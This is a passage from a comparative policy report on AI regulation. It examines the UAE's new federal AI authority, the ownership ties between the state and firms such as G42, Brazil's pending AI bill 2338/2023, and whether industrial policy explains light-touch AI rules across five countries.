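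Even this regulator is close to the business it regulates. Gulf News' *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks* quoted Jacques Visser as the data protection commissioner, praising a "more collaborative" approach to AI. LexisNexis quoted him in 2026 as chief legal officer of the DIFC Authority, which runs the free zone and competes for tenants. The DIFC still has a stronger commercial reason than the mainland to enforce its rules, because foreign banks come for predictable law and would leave if the rules were a sham.

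### The federal authority and the law for officials

On 14 June 2026 the prime minister announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, with Al Olama as chairman. It reports directly to the Cabinet and takes over the work of the AI Office, the Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists its functions, which include leading the national AI strategy, raising the digital economy's share of GDP, proposing legislation, managing government data, setting standards for data and AI, and "ensuring compliance across federal entities".

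The last phrase limits the Authority's checks to ministries and other federal bodies. The announcement gave it no power to inspect private developers, demand their test results or fine them. The Authority is part of the government, under the Cabinet, so it has less independence than a typical data protection regulator in Europe. It also has to promote AI while setting standards for it. India's coordinating bodies can't fine companies either, but its sector regulators can.

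Lawyers mostly welcomed the Authority because it could end the confusion over personal data. Morgan Lewis reported that the market expects it to finish the missing rules and start enforcing them, though the firm was unsure whether digital government would take priority over that work. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* described a wide range of possible next steps, from guidance to a comprehensive AI law. By early December the Authority appeared to have issued no rules for companies.

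The Cabinet has moved faster on its own use of AI. On 25 November it approved a strategy for AI assistants and shared national infrastructure to run them, and reviewed plans for "Mira", a personal assistant that all users of government services should have from March 2027. The UAE then issued a federal decree-law on AI in federal bodies, which Al Amir (2026) described on 8 December in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*.

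Under the decree-law, federal bodies may use AI in their legal functions without amending each statute that governs them. They must classify the risks of a system before and during its use, and keep human oversight in proportion to those risks. They must tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them. Existing rights to complain or appeal still apply. AI may analyse a case and recommend an outcome, but it may not exercise discretion that the law gives to an official.

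Much depends on what counts as discretion. A system can renew a trade licence if the law grants one to anyone with the right papers, but a person has to decide if the law lets an official refuse "in the public interest". An official who receives 300 recommendations a day and accepts nearly all of them decides in name only, which is a form of the automation bias that Singapore's framework warns about. The target of half of all government operations in two years will put ministries under pressure to allow this. The Cabinet still has to write the detailed regulations, which could limit caseloads or require spot checks.

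The decree-law's duties to explain and oversee are as strict as many European ones, but they apply only to federal bodies. Private companies, such as a mainland bank that refuses a loan based on an algorithm's recommendation, have no equivalent duties under this law, and neither does the government of Abu Dhabi.

### Using AI to write the law

In April 2025 the UAE announced that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to draft and amend laws. The IAPP called this "AI for regulation rather than regulation of AI", according to the training company Directors' Institute.

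Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* reports the method described in a government white paper of January 2026. Officials would first put all the country's statutes, regulations and court rulings, including those of the free zones, into one machine-readable system, which the government calls a "digital twin" of the regulatory system. Software would search it for gaps and contradictions and draft amendments within limits that people set. Once a law was in force, the system would measure its effects against chosen targets, and officials could respond with guidance or a small change. An authorised person would have to approve each critical step.

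The idea suits a country with seven emirates, federal law and two common-law free zones, where businesses may struggle to find out which rule applies. The first announcement presented speed as a main benefit, but in its white paper the government ranks clarity and coherence above speed. The harder problem is choosing the system's targets. If the system scored a privacy rule by the number of new companies and the cost of compliance, it would keep recommending a weaker rule, because the harm from lost privacy rarely shows up in those figures. In other countries, a newspaper or an opposition party might notice that the rules were getting weaker.

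### Who controls the developers

Three organisations matter most, and all are in Abu Dhabi.

The Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon language models, is the simplest case. It is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. The state pays for the research and owns the results, and it has let anyone download most Falcon models.

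G42 runs data centres and develops AI products, including the Jais models for Arabic. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of President Mohamed bin Zayed, who also rules Abu Dhabi. Its shareholders include the state fund Mubadala and Microsoft, which bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024. G42 hasn't published a full breakdown of its shareholders, so "state-owned" is not quite accurate, but "private" would be more misleading because its chairman is one of the most powerful people in the state.

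MGX invests in AI infrastructure and in AI companies, including OpenAI. It launched in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, and Sheikh Tahnoon became its chairman.

Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI regulator, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The emirate created the council by law in January 2024 to regulate and oversee AI projects, research, infrastructure and investment there, according to Latham & Watkins. Its original members included Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, and Faisal Al Bannai, who leads the council that owns the Technology Innovation Institute.

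The federal Authority is separate because it answers to a Cabinet under the ruler of Dubai. But its chairman, Al Olama, is a minister of state, and the president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoon, chairs the companies that would most need supervision. It is hard to imagine Al Olama ordering G42 to withdraw a model against Sheikh Tahnoon's wishes.

### Instruction without inspection

Suppose Orrin were an Abu Dhabi company with ownership like G42's, and its safety team again wanted four weeks of tests while its sales team wanted to launch on Monday.

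On the optimistic reading, the UAE is the easiest case to regulate. The chairman can order the delay in one phone call. No one has to prove that a statute covers the company, and the company won't spend a year fighting the order in court. The state can see everything the developer sees, whereas Japanese officials reported that some companies ignored their questions. An owner with oil wealth can also afford to lose a month's sales.

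Under pressure from Washington, G42 said in late 2023 that it was cutting its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, and by early 2024 its investment arm had sold its shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. No Emirati law required either step. The episode shows that G42's owners can change the company's course quickly when they want to, but in this case the demand came from a foreign government that controlled G42's access to American chips.

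In the pessimistic reading, Orrin's chairman wants to launch on Monday, perhaps because a summit opens on Tuesday. The safety team can't appeal to the emirate's AI council, because he chairs that too. The federal Authority's compliance role covers federal bodies. If Orrin counts as a government authority, the personal data law doesn't apply to it either. An engineer who told a journalist could face prosecution, and most engineers in the UAE are foreigners whose right to live there usually depends on their job.

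State ownership alone doesn't cause this. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, owns about half of the telecoms group Singtel, yet IMDA has fined Singtel over network failures. IMDA can do so because it has its own powers, it publishes its decisions, and its head doesn't run Singtel. The UAE could adopt the same arrangement without selling any shares.

An owner's instruction binds a company as firmly as a statute would, but it is not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exists, whether the company followed it or whether the owner later withdrew it. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute have both signed international safety pledges, but their owners could privately relax the policies behind those pledges. Private rivals also have reason to worry, because a start-up that competes with G42 in Abu Dhabi needs the goodwill of a council that G42's chairman leads.

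The optimistic reading is right about the owner's power, but it depends on the owner wanting caution, which the public cannot check.

### What critics can publish

Emiratis discuss AI regulation in print. Nidal Al Tunaiji (2026), in *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* ("The Emirates writes the law of the future"), a column in the Dubai newspaper *Al Bayan*, asked who is responsible when an algorithm makes a mistake about someone's future. Al Tunaiji called for flexible legislation that protects people and divides responsibility among those who develop, run and use AI systems. These are the right questions, and the column's tone is confident in the government. Al Tunaiji named no company or failure, and Dubai's official media group publishes the paper.

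Criticising the state in public can be legally risky in the UAE. The 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who spread false news or publish material online that damages the reputation of the state or its institutions. Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights activist, received a ten-year sentence in 2018, largely for posts on social media. Foreign researchers have reason to be careful too. In the same year a court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been studying the UAE's security policy, to life in prison for spying. Hedges denied it, and the president pardoned him within days. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council said that nobody may use AI to depict national symbols or public figures without prior approval.

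The most detailed scrutiny of an Emirati AI company has therefore come from abroad. In December 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American officials regarded ToTok, a popular messaging app, as a spying tool of the UAE government. The app offered free internet calls, which the UAE blocked on WhatsApp and Skype. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced links between ToTok and Sheikh Tahnoon's businesses, and the Associated Press found that G42 was listed as the sole shareholder of ToTok's company in the ADGM. ToTok's founders denied spying. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, but no Emirati regulator is known to have published an investigation.

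The case predates the current rules and concerned surveillance rather than language model safety. It is still the closest thing to a test of what happens when a company with these owners faces serious allegations. The only public consequences came from two American app stores.

Anyone can download most versions of Falcon and test them for bias or dangerous abilities without permission from Abu Dhabi, although only after release. Outsiders can't do this with Mira, the government's planned assistant, or with the systems that will help federal officials decide cases. For those, the public will depend on the notices that the new decree-law requires and on whatever the Cabinet chooses to publish.

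## Brazil: a binding, rights-based bill that has not become law

Brazil's Congress is trying to put duties on private AI companies by statute, which the UAE's government could probably do within months but has chosen not to. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 and does not appear to have voted on it by 6 December 2026. Meanwhile, AI companies in Brazil are subject to general laws and overseen by the data protection authority and several sector regulators.

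### The case for a statute

Supporters of the bill base their case on the constitution, which Brazil adopted in 1988, three years after a military dictatorship ended. It contains a long list of rights that people can enforce in court, and Congress added the protection of personal data in 2022. Supporters argue that software that helps decide who gets a job, a hospital bed or a visit from the police affects these rights, so the state can't leave the safeguards to the company that sells the software.

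*Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies by the civil society coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, gives the example of a man whom police detained at a stadium because a facial recognition system had mistaken him for somebody else. The coalition, which has more than 50 member groups, argues that such errors take away the presumption of innocence and fall hardest on black Brazilians. A voluntary code would have done little for him, because he wasn't a customer of the company that made the system and couldn't take his business elsewhere.

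The precedent for the bill is the 2018 data protection law, which Congress modelled on the EU's. Supporters see that law as proof that Brazil can regulate technology across all sectors and that companies will adapt. Its history also shows how easily a right can be weakened. As first passed, the law let people demand that a person review automated decisions about them. President Temer's government removed the requirement for a human reviewer later that year, and in 2019 President Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore it.

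The third argument concerns foreign platforms. In May 2023, shortly before the Chamber was due to vote on a bill about online disinformation, Google put a link on its Brazilian search page to a text criticising the bill. The Chamber's leaders postponed the vote, and the bill never passed. Google said it was contributing to a public debate, and many conservative deputies opposed the bill regardless. But supporters of regulation concluded that an individual user with a complaint had little chance against a company that could lobby the whole country from its home page.

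### What the Senate passed

The bill is based on the work of a commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, and senators filed more than 240 amendments. A special committee approved the final version on 5 December 2024, as Zanatta and Rielli (2024) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. The full Senate passed it five days later. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. A law firm's summary, TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), calls the vote unanimous.

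Like the EU's AI Act, the bill sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. In the revised text of December 2024 from Brazil's National Congress (2024), the banned uses include:

- manipulating people into harming themselves or others
- predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour
- producing child sexual abuse material
- social scoring by the state
- autonomous weapons

The bill also bans real-time facial recognition in public places, with four exceptions, including searching for missing people and recapturing fugitives. It does not apply to systems used only for national defence, so its ban on weapons covers little.

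The bill classes twelve kinds of use as high risk, including hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, border control and help for judges. Anyone who deals with an AI system would have the right to know they are doing so, to keep their data private and to be free from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system would also have the right to get an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human review.

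The bill would require companies that develop or deploy a high-risk system to test it, keep records and reduce discriminatory bias. Before release, they would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment that describes the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights and the measures taken against the risks. They would have to update the assessment over the system's life and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. They would also have to report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk would have further duties.

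The bill creates no new liability regime. Consumers would sue under the Consumer Defence Code, which usually makes a supplier pay for harm from a defective service without proof of fault. Other victims would sue under the Civil Code. But the bill would require judges to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is the weaker party or if the way the system works makes the claim too hard to prove. Idec (2024), a consumer group, had wanted strict liability for all AI systems, shared among every company involved.

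The bill would allow fines of up to 2% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (roughly $10 million) per violation, the same ceilings as in the data protection law. The cap favours large companies, whereas the EU applies the higher of its two limits to them. Although the bill's supporters are concerned about foreign platforms, the fine would matter little to the largest ones. They would have more reason to fear the regulators' power to suspend an AI system temporarily or permanently.

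The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate the regulators in a National System for Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA). Each regulator would supervise AI in its own sector, with the central bank covering banks and the health regulators covering medicine. The ANPD would also directly supervise any activity without its own regulator. This covers a gap that India's government left open, since a general-purpose chatbot belongs to no sector. In March 2026, CGI.br, the committee of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups that guides Brazil's internet policy, backed both the division by sector and the ANPD's role.

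The Senate's text was less strict in several places than the bill Pacheco introduced, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). Deputies have heard demands to make the text stricter again.

| Point | Bill as introduced, 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 | What Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment of a system's risk | Compulsory for every system | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative AI | Compulsory, with relief for small firms |
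| Credit scoring | High risk | Not named | High risk |
| Algorithms that choose what social media users see | Not named | Not named, after committee drafts had listed them | High risk |
| Live facial recognition by police | Only under a specific federal law and with a judge's permission | Banned, with four exceptions | Banned outright |

The committee dropped social media algorithms from the list in the week before the vote, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service. The coalition also objects that some bans cover only systems built "for the purpose of" the harm, so a tool that can generate child abuse images might escape the ban if nobody designed it for that. The same article narrows this gap by requiring developers to take measures against such uses.

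### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender, Banco Ipê, has built a model that scores loan applications from income, payment history and home address. Marta, a hairdresser on the outskirts of Recife, applies for R$8,000 to buy equipment, and the bank refuses within seconds.

Most of Marta's rights depend on whether the model is high risk, and the Senate left that open. The bill has no high-risk category for credit scoring, which Idec was already calling a gap in May 2024. It does have a category for systems that decide access to private or public services "considered essential", but it doesn't define that phrase. The central bank would probably decide whether the model is high risk, since each sector regulator would list the high-risk uses in its own market.

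If the central bank left credit off its list, Banco Ipê could skip even the preliminary assessment. Marta would have the right to know that she was dealing with AI. Discrimination would be illegal, but she would have little way to discover it. She could still use the 2018 data protection law to ask for a review and for the criteria behind the decision, though another program might do the review.

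If the central bank listed credit, Banco Ipê would have to assess the model before using it. Suppose the assessment shows that the model refuses 9% of reliable borrowers from central districts and 17% of those from the outskirts, mainly because of their addresses. The bank has not used race, but the bill also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion unfairly disadvantages a group. Banco Ipê would have to reduce the gap, perhaps by dropping the address and testing again, and share the assessment with the central bank.

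Marta would get a free explanation in plain language, and she could contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it. The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, and the bank need not provide human supervision if it can show that this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A bank with two million applications a year would surely try that argument. If Marta sued, the judge could make the bank prove that its model had treated her fairly.

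Banks object less to these duties than to the number of authorities that might enforce them. Their federation, Febraban, set out its position in slides for the Chamber's AI committee, which the Câmara dos Deputados published as *Inteligência Artificial*. The banks expected to spend R$47.8 billion on technology in 2025, including R$1.8 billion on AI, 61% more than the year before. Febraban wanted the central bank alone to regulate and punish banks, because it already inspects them and understands their risks. Febraban also saw no reason to punish the same conduct differently because a bank had used a particular technology.

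That last point is a good one, and the bill only partly addresses it, by telling regulators to consider penalties already imposed for the same act. But the existing rules that Febraban cited, on risk management, capital, cybersecurity and cloud services, mostly protect the bank and its depositors. A model that refuses too many reliable hairdressers may be safe for the bank, so a regulator that looks only at the bank's safety could miss what happened to Marta.

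### Where companies would write their own rules

Much of the bill is co-regulation. Companies could write codes of good practice, alone or through associations, covering complaints, safety standards and technical standards. Sector regulators would approve the codes, and a company that followed one would be treated somewhat more leniently if it later broke the law. Febraban, the Brazilian banking federation, has run a self-regulation scheme for banks since 2008, so it could quickly draft a code on credit models for the central bank to approve.

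Companies could also form non-profit bodies to set technical criteria, share experience and receive warnings about risks, as long as the companies didn't use them to restrict competition. Regulators could accredit outside assessors to certify that a company meets its duties under the bill. Singapore accredited its first AI testers in October 2026, but they check companies against voluntary frameworks. The bill also provides for regulatory sandboxes, whose participants would remain liable for any harm to others.

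The bill gives companies the most freedom by making the preliminary assessment optional for most systems. A company can decide that its product isn't high risk without documenting the decision, and the ANPD can reclassify the product only after learning about it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that a compulsory assessment would not hold back innovation, since the bill exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. This argument is convincing for large companies, but even a short form for each product could become a nuisance for a start-up with dozens of small ones, which is why the coalition would let regulators excuse small firms.

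Business had a good opportunity to comment on these provisions. On 4 September 2024 the Senate's committee held a session on self-regulation with five speakers, none of whom represented a consumer group: two from industry associations, one from a policy centre in Washington, one from a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, and a lawyer.

### Payment for training data

The copyright chapter caused one of the most bitter disputes. Developers that train on protected work would have to publish a summary of what they used and pay for it. Copyright owners could forbid the use of their work. Universities, museums, archives and libraries could mine texts for non-commercial research without paying.

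If Orrin, the invented chatbot developer, trained on 200,000 articles from a Brazilian newspaper, the newspaper could negotiate a price itself, join a collective that negotiates for many publishers, or let Orrin use the articles for free. The price should be reasonable and reflect Orrin's size and how much the chatbot competes with the newspaper, but the bill gives no formula. In India, by contrast, a court has provisionally found that an existing exception covered a similar use.

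Artists and publishers argue that developers are using their work to build products that will compete with them. The argument is strongest for a newspaper whose readers can get the news from a chatbot instead. Developers answer that no one can work out what one article among billions contributed to a model. They also argue that the bill is unfair because a foreign company that trains its models abroad may be able to avoid paying, while a Brazilian firm building a Portuguese model in São Paulo would have to pay. Senator Efraim Filho proposed deleting the payment article. The committee partly accepted his amendment but kept the article in the bill.

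### The opponents' case

Many opponents would accept a much shorter law. In September 2021 the Chamber passed Bill 21/2020, a short set of principles that left most enforcement to existing regulators. The Senate shelved that bill on the day it passed Bill 2338, which included some of the earlier bill's provisions. During the debate Senator Esperidião Amin proposed a 16-article substitute based on principles, then withdrew it. A short law would let courts and regulators apply general principles to technology that legislators can't predict, but it would give someone like Marta no procedure to use.

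Another objection is that companies would have to wait years to learn exactly what the law required. The Senate's text leaves a great deal to later regulation, including the definition of a serious incident and the deadline for explaining a decision, which the 2023 bill had set at 15 days. The Senate's text offers lighter regimes for start-ups, open-source systems and projects of public interest, but the regulators would also have to define those.

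Sector specialists object to the ANPD's role. In slides from September 2025, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, a researcher proposed that the regulators elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years and that sector agencies have the final say. This would protect the agencies' expertise, but it would also make regulation depend on each agency's willingness to act, and agencies that work closely with an industry are sometimes reluctant to police it.

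Conservatives' main worry was censorship. Amin tried to remove wording connected with "fake news", and the bill still includes the "integrity of information" among its foundations. To people who already thought the courts had gone too far against right-wing speech online, such wording looked like another tool for officials to decide what is true. Dropping social media algorithms from the high-risk list greatly weakened this objection, but it also excluded a use of AI that affects nearly every Brazilian with a phone.

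### Why the Chamber has not voted

One obstacle was constitutional, because in Brazil only the president can propose a law that creates federal executive bodies or gives them new duties. The senators tried to get round this by merely "authorising" the executive to set up the SIA. The same problem arose in 2018, when Temer vetoed the part of the data protection law that created the ANPD and then set it up himself. TozziniFreire reported that in December 2025 President Lula's government sent Congress a companion bill that would establish the SIA and name the ANPD as coordinator. This solved the legal problem but gave deputies a second text to negotiate.

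Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, then agreed with the bill's rapporteur, the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, that Ribeiro would present his version on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. Neither happened on schedule. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that progress also depended on talks with the Senate.

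Motta had a practical reason to wait for the Senate. The bill began there, so any changes the Chamber makes must go back to senators, who can reject them and restore their own text. Deputies could take a difficult vote on copyright and then have the Senate undo the change.

By July the leaders had postponed the vote until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). All 513 seats in the Chamber were at stake. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

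Supporters also blame deputies aligned with the large technology companies. This is hard to measure because, without a vote, there is no record of who opposed the bill. There is suggestive evidence from the Senate, where the left-leaning news site Brasil de Fato attributed a failed attempt to vote in committee to resistance from the right and lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry. But Eduardo Gomes, the senator who wrote the committee's report, belongs to Bolsonaro's party, so the division did not simply follow party lines. American trade pressure over Brazil's digital rules gave hesitant deputies another reason to delay.

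Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, since the Chamber has moved against technology companies in other bills. In June 2026 its science and technology committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights in AI, with human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In early December the full Chamber passed a bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, according to Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026). That bill, which now goes to the Senate, has an advantage over the AI bill because many Brazilian companies would gain from curbs on large platforms, whereas Brazilian banks, hospitals and software firms would themselves have to obey the AI law.

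The bill will not lapse with the election, because under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate or the president carry over to the next Congress, which opens in February 2027. But special committees end with the old Congress, so deputies may have to choose a new committee and rapporteur, and parts of the negotiation could start again.

### The rules that already bind companies

The ANPD has been the most active regulator. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts on Facebook and Instagram to train AI or face a daily fine of R$50,000. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users clearly what it was doing and make it easier to opt out. The case is good evidence that a general privacy law can change how a foreign developer trains its models. But the ANPD could act only because the training involved personal data. It could not have acted against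 Orrin for failing to test whether its chatbot can write malware.

Children have stronger protection. In August 2025 a popular YouTuber, Felca, published a video about the sexualisation of children on social media, and within weeks Congress passed a bill that had been pending since 2022. Since March 2026 the law has applied to online services that minors are likely to use, which is wide enough to include a popular chatbot. Companies must build in safeguards, check ages reliably where content is unsuitable for minors, and provide tools for parents. The ANPD enforces the law, and fines can reach R$50 million per violation. As with election deepfakes in Singapore, legislators acted quickly once the harm was visible and easy to describe.

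The Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections, writes binding rules for each campaign. In February 2024 it banned deepfakes in campaigning, required labels on other AI-made material and barred campaigns from using chatbots to impersonate a candidate. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to stand or, if elected, the seat. Startupi described the requirements for 2026 as immediate and severe. They cover campaigns and the platforms that carry their messages, but not other uses of AI.

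Other regulators have made AI rules for parts of their own fields. In April 2025 the telecoms regulator, Anatel, adopted eight binding principles for operators' use of AI, including non-discrimination and transparency. Since 26 August 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine has required doctors to keep the final say over diagnoses and treatment, and has barred AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients, according to TozziniFreire. The council can discipline doctors but probably not software companies, so patients can still ask a chatbot about their symptoms and get an answer.

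The ANPD is also testing supervision in a sandbox, which began its first cycle in March 2026 with three companies. One makes security software for AI agents, another manages railway traffic in real time, and the third has built a medical assistant. The ANPD's first report, in July, found that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo centre that works with them. The sandbox ends in December 2026. The ANPD still lacks the coordinating role that the Senate voted to give it two years ago.

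## Does industrial policy explain the choices?

Brazil's government is spending billions on AI while backing a bill that would let regulators fine AI companies, so a state can both promote and regulate an industry. Commentators often assume that India, Japan, Singapore and the UAE saw a conflict between the two and chose light regulation to attract investment. On this view, light regulation was part of their industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through money, infrastructure, procurement or favourable rules.

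Many ministers have talked as if industrial policy explains their governments' choices, but their statements alone don't show that it does. If it does, official texts should also cite competitiveness, the rules should spare domestic companies that build AI, and governments should loosen rules when investment is at stake. The rules should also stay soft as the risks grow, because the investment would still be at stake. That last prediction is the most useful, since a government that merely thought the risks were small would also start with soft rules, but would toughen them once the risks looked larger.

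### Money, chips and data centres

India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with Rs 10,372 crore over five years, then about $1.25 billion. The largest share goes to cheap computing. Private companies buy the GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculations), and the government subsidises the Indian start-ups and researchers who rent them. The government had planned for 10,000 GPUs and had 38,000 by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's senior civil servant, told Choudhury and Tripathi in *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally* that companies are best placed to build computing capacity, so the state assures them of demand. He also wanted Indian models so that India would not depend too heavily on those from a single country.

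Demand has been the weak point. In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), officials said too few Indian customers were using the chips, so the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August. The whole fleet could supply that in about ten days, although the companies building large models may use far more. In the next round, the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs. If it bought every hour at the average lowest bid so far, about Rs 115, it would spend roughly Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half the Mission's original outlay.

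Users already pay little, about Rs 65 an hour according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper without any help and that the money should go into data in India's many languages. India had cheap chips and no AI statute, yet many of the chips still lacked users, so light regulation was not enough to create an industry.

India's larger sums are outside the Mission. At the February summit, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw put infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion, though such pledges often shrink before construction. The 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell globally from Indian data centres. In July the Cabinet approved Rs 1.27 trillion for the chip industry, about twelve times the Mission's outlay, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0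 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

Japan's draft AI budget for the fiscal year that began in April 2026 came to ¥502.7 billion, or about $3.2 billion. Of this, ¥455.9 billion was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI, including ¥387.3 billion for a model meant to run robots and other machines, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. AI governance got ¥1.1 billion, about 0.2% of the total. Writing rules costs little, so the small share doesn't prove indifference to safety, but ¥1.1 billion wouldn't pay for many people who can test a frontier model. In November 2024 the government had also promised at least ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030.

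Singapore's programmes are smaller. In 2024 the government committed more than S$1 billion over five years to computing, talent and industry, and in January 2026 it announced a similar sum for public AI research through 2030. Under the 2026 budget, companies can deduct four times their first S$50,000 of qualifying AI spending each year. At Singapore's 17% tax rate, a company that spends S$50,000 saves S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction.

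Singapore and the UAE differ on data centres. Singapore stopped approving most new ones from 2019 to 2022 because they used too much electricity and land, and its 2024 plan made room for at least 300 megawatts more. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than sixteen times that minimum. G42, the Abu Dhabi company chaired by the president's brother, is building it with American partners. OpenAI is to use a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, and the partners planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

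The campus needs American chips, which gives Washington a say in how the UAE uses them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including India, Singapore, the UAE and Brazil, but not Japan. The Trump administration dropped it that May and negotiated country by country. Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE also promised to finance or build data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips or their equivalent, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

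G42 therefore has binding obligations, but they come from a foreign government and are meant to keep China from getting the chips. They don't require G42 to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Brazil's national AI plan allocates R$23 billion, about $4 billion, for 2024 to 2028, mainly for computing infrastructure and Portuguese-language models, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. In September 2025 the government added Redata, a package of tax breaks for data centre equipment, by provisional measure. This type of presidential decree lapses within months unless Congress approves it, so the tax breaks, like the AI bill, needed Congress's approval.

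### How the four predictions fare

| Prediction | Japan | India | Singapore | UAE | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts cite competitiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules spare domestic builders | Mostly; the planned duties would fall mainly on foreign firms | Yes so far; binding rules target platforms | Yes, but they spare foreign builders too | Yes; the largest are close to the state | No; they would pay for training data |
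| Rules loosen when investment is at stake | Yes, in 2024, and for personal data in 2026 | Yes, in March 2024 | Unclear; it restricted data centres | No clear case; a free zone proposed tighter rules | Partly; the Senate cut some duties but kept copyright payments |
| Rules stay soft as risks grow | No; officials are drafting penalties | No; ministers want a law, but no draft exists | Yes so far | Yes for companies | Doesn't apply; the bill was binding from the start |

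The top row is almost worthless as evidence, because politicians everywhere say they want a competitive economy, whatever rules they write. Brazil's binding bill lists innovation and free competition among its foundations, and the EU says its AI Act supports innovation.

The second row is more informative. Brazil fails this test because its copyright payments would burden domestic model builders more than rivals that train abroad. A coalition that includes the Brazilian software association and farm business groups wants Congress either to drop the copyright chapter or to copy the EU, where companies may mine protected works unless the owner objects. It argues that Brazil would subsidise data centres and then make it too expensive to train models in them. Senators heard this good argument and still kept the payment article, which is evidence that the interests of Brazilian authors and musicians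 could outweigh an industrial aim.

Japan took the opposite approach to training data. Its copyright law already lets companies train commercial models on protected works in most cases. The government has drafted a code asking AI companies to disclose how they collect training data, but Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* notes that it is not legally binding. Under the December 2025 version, a company could either follow the principles or explain publicly why it didn't. Japan has thus kept to soft law on copyright, where binding duties would burden the domestic model builders it subsidises, even while it drafts penalties in other areas.

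The best example in the third row is India's withdrawal of its permission rule in March 2024, after start-up founders and investors objected. But the rule was also badly drafted, so a ministry with no interest in investment might still have withdrawn it. Governments with binding law also loosen their rules, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in May 2026.

Singapore's restrictions on data centres count against the claim. Investors wanted to build them, but the government refused for about three years. It seems to accept losing some investment when it can measure the drawbacks of that investment, as it could with the data centres' electricity use. The harm from a missing safety rule is much harder to measure.

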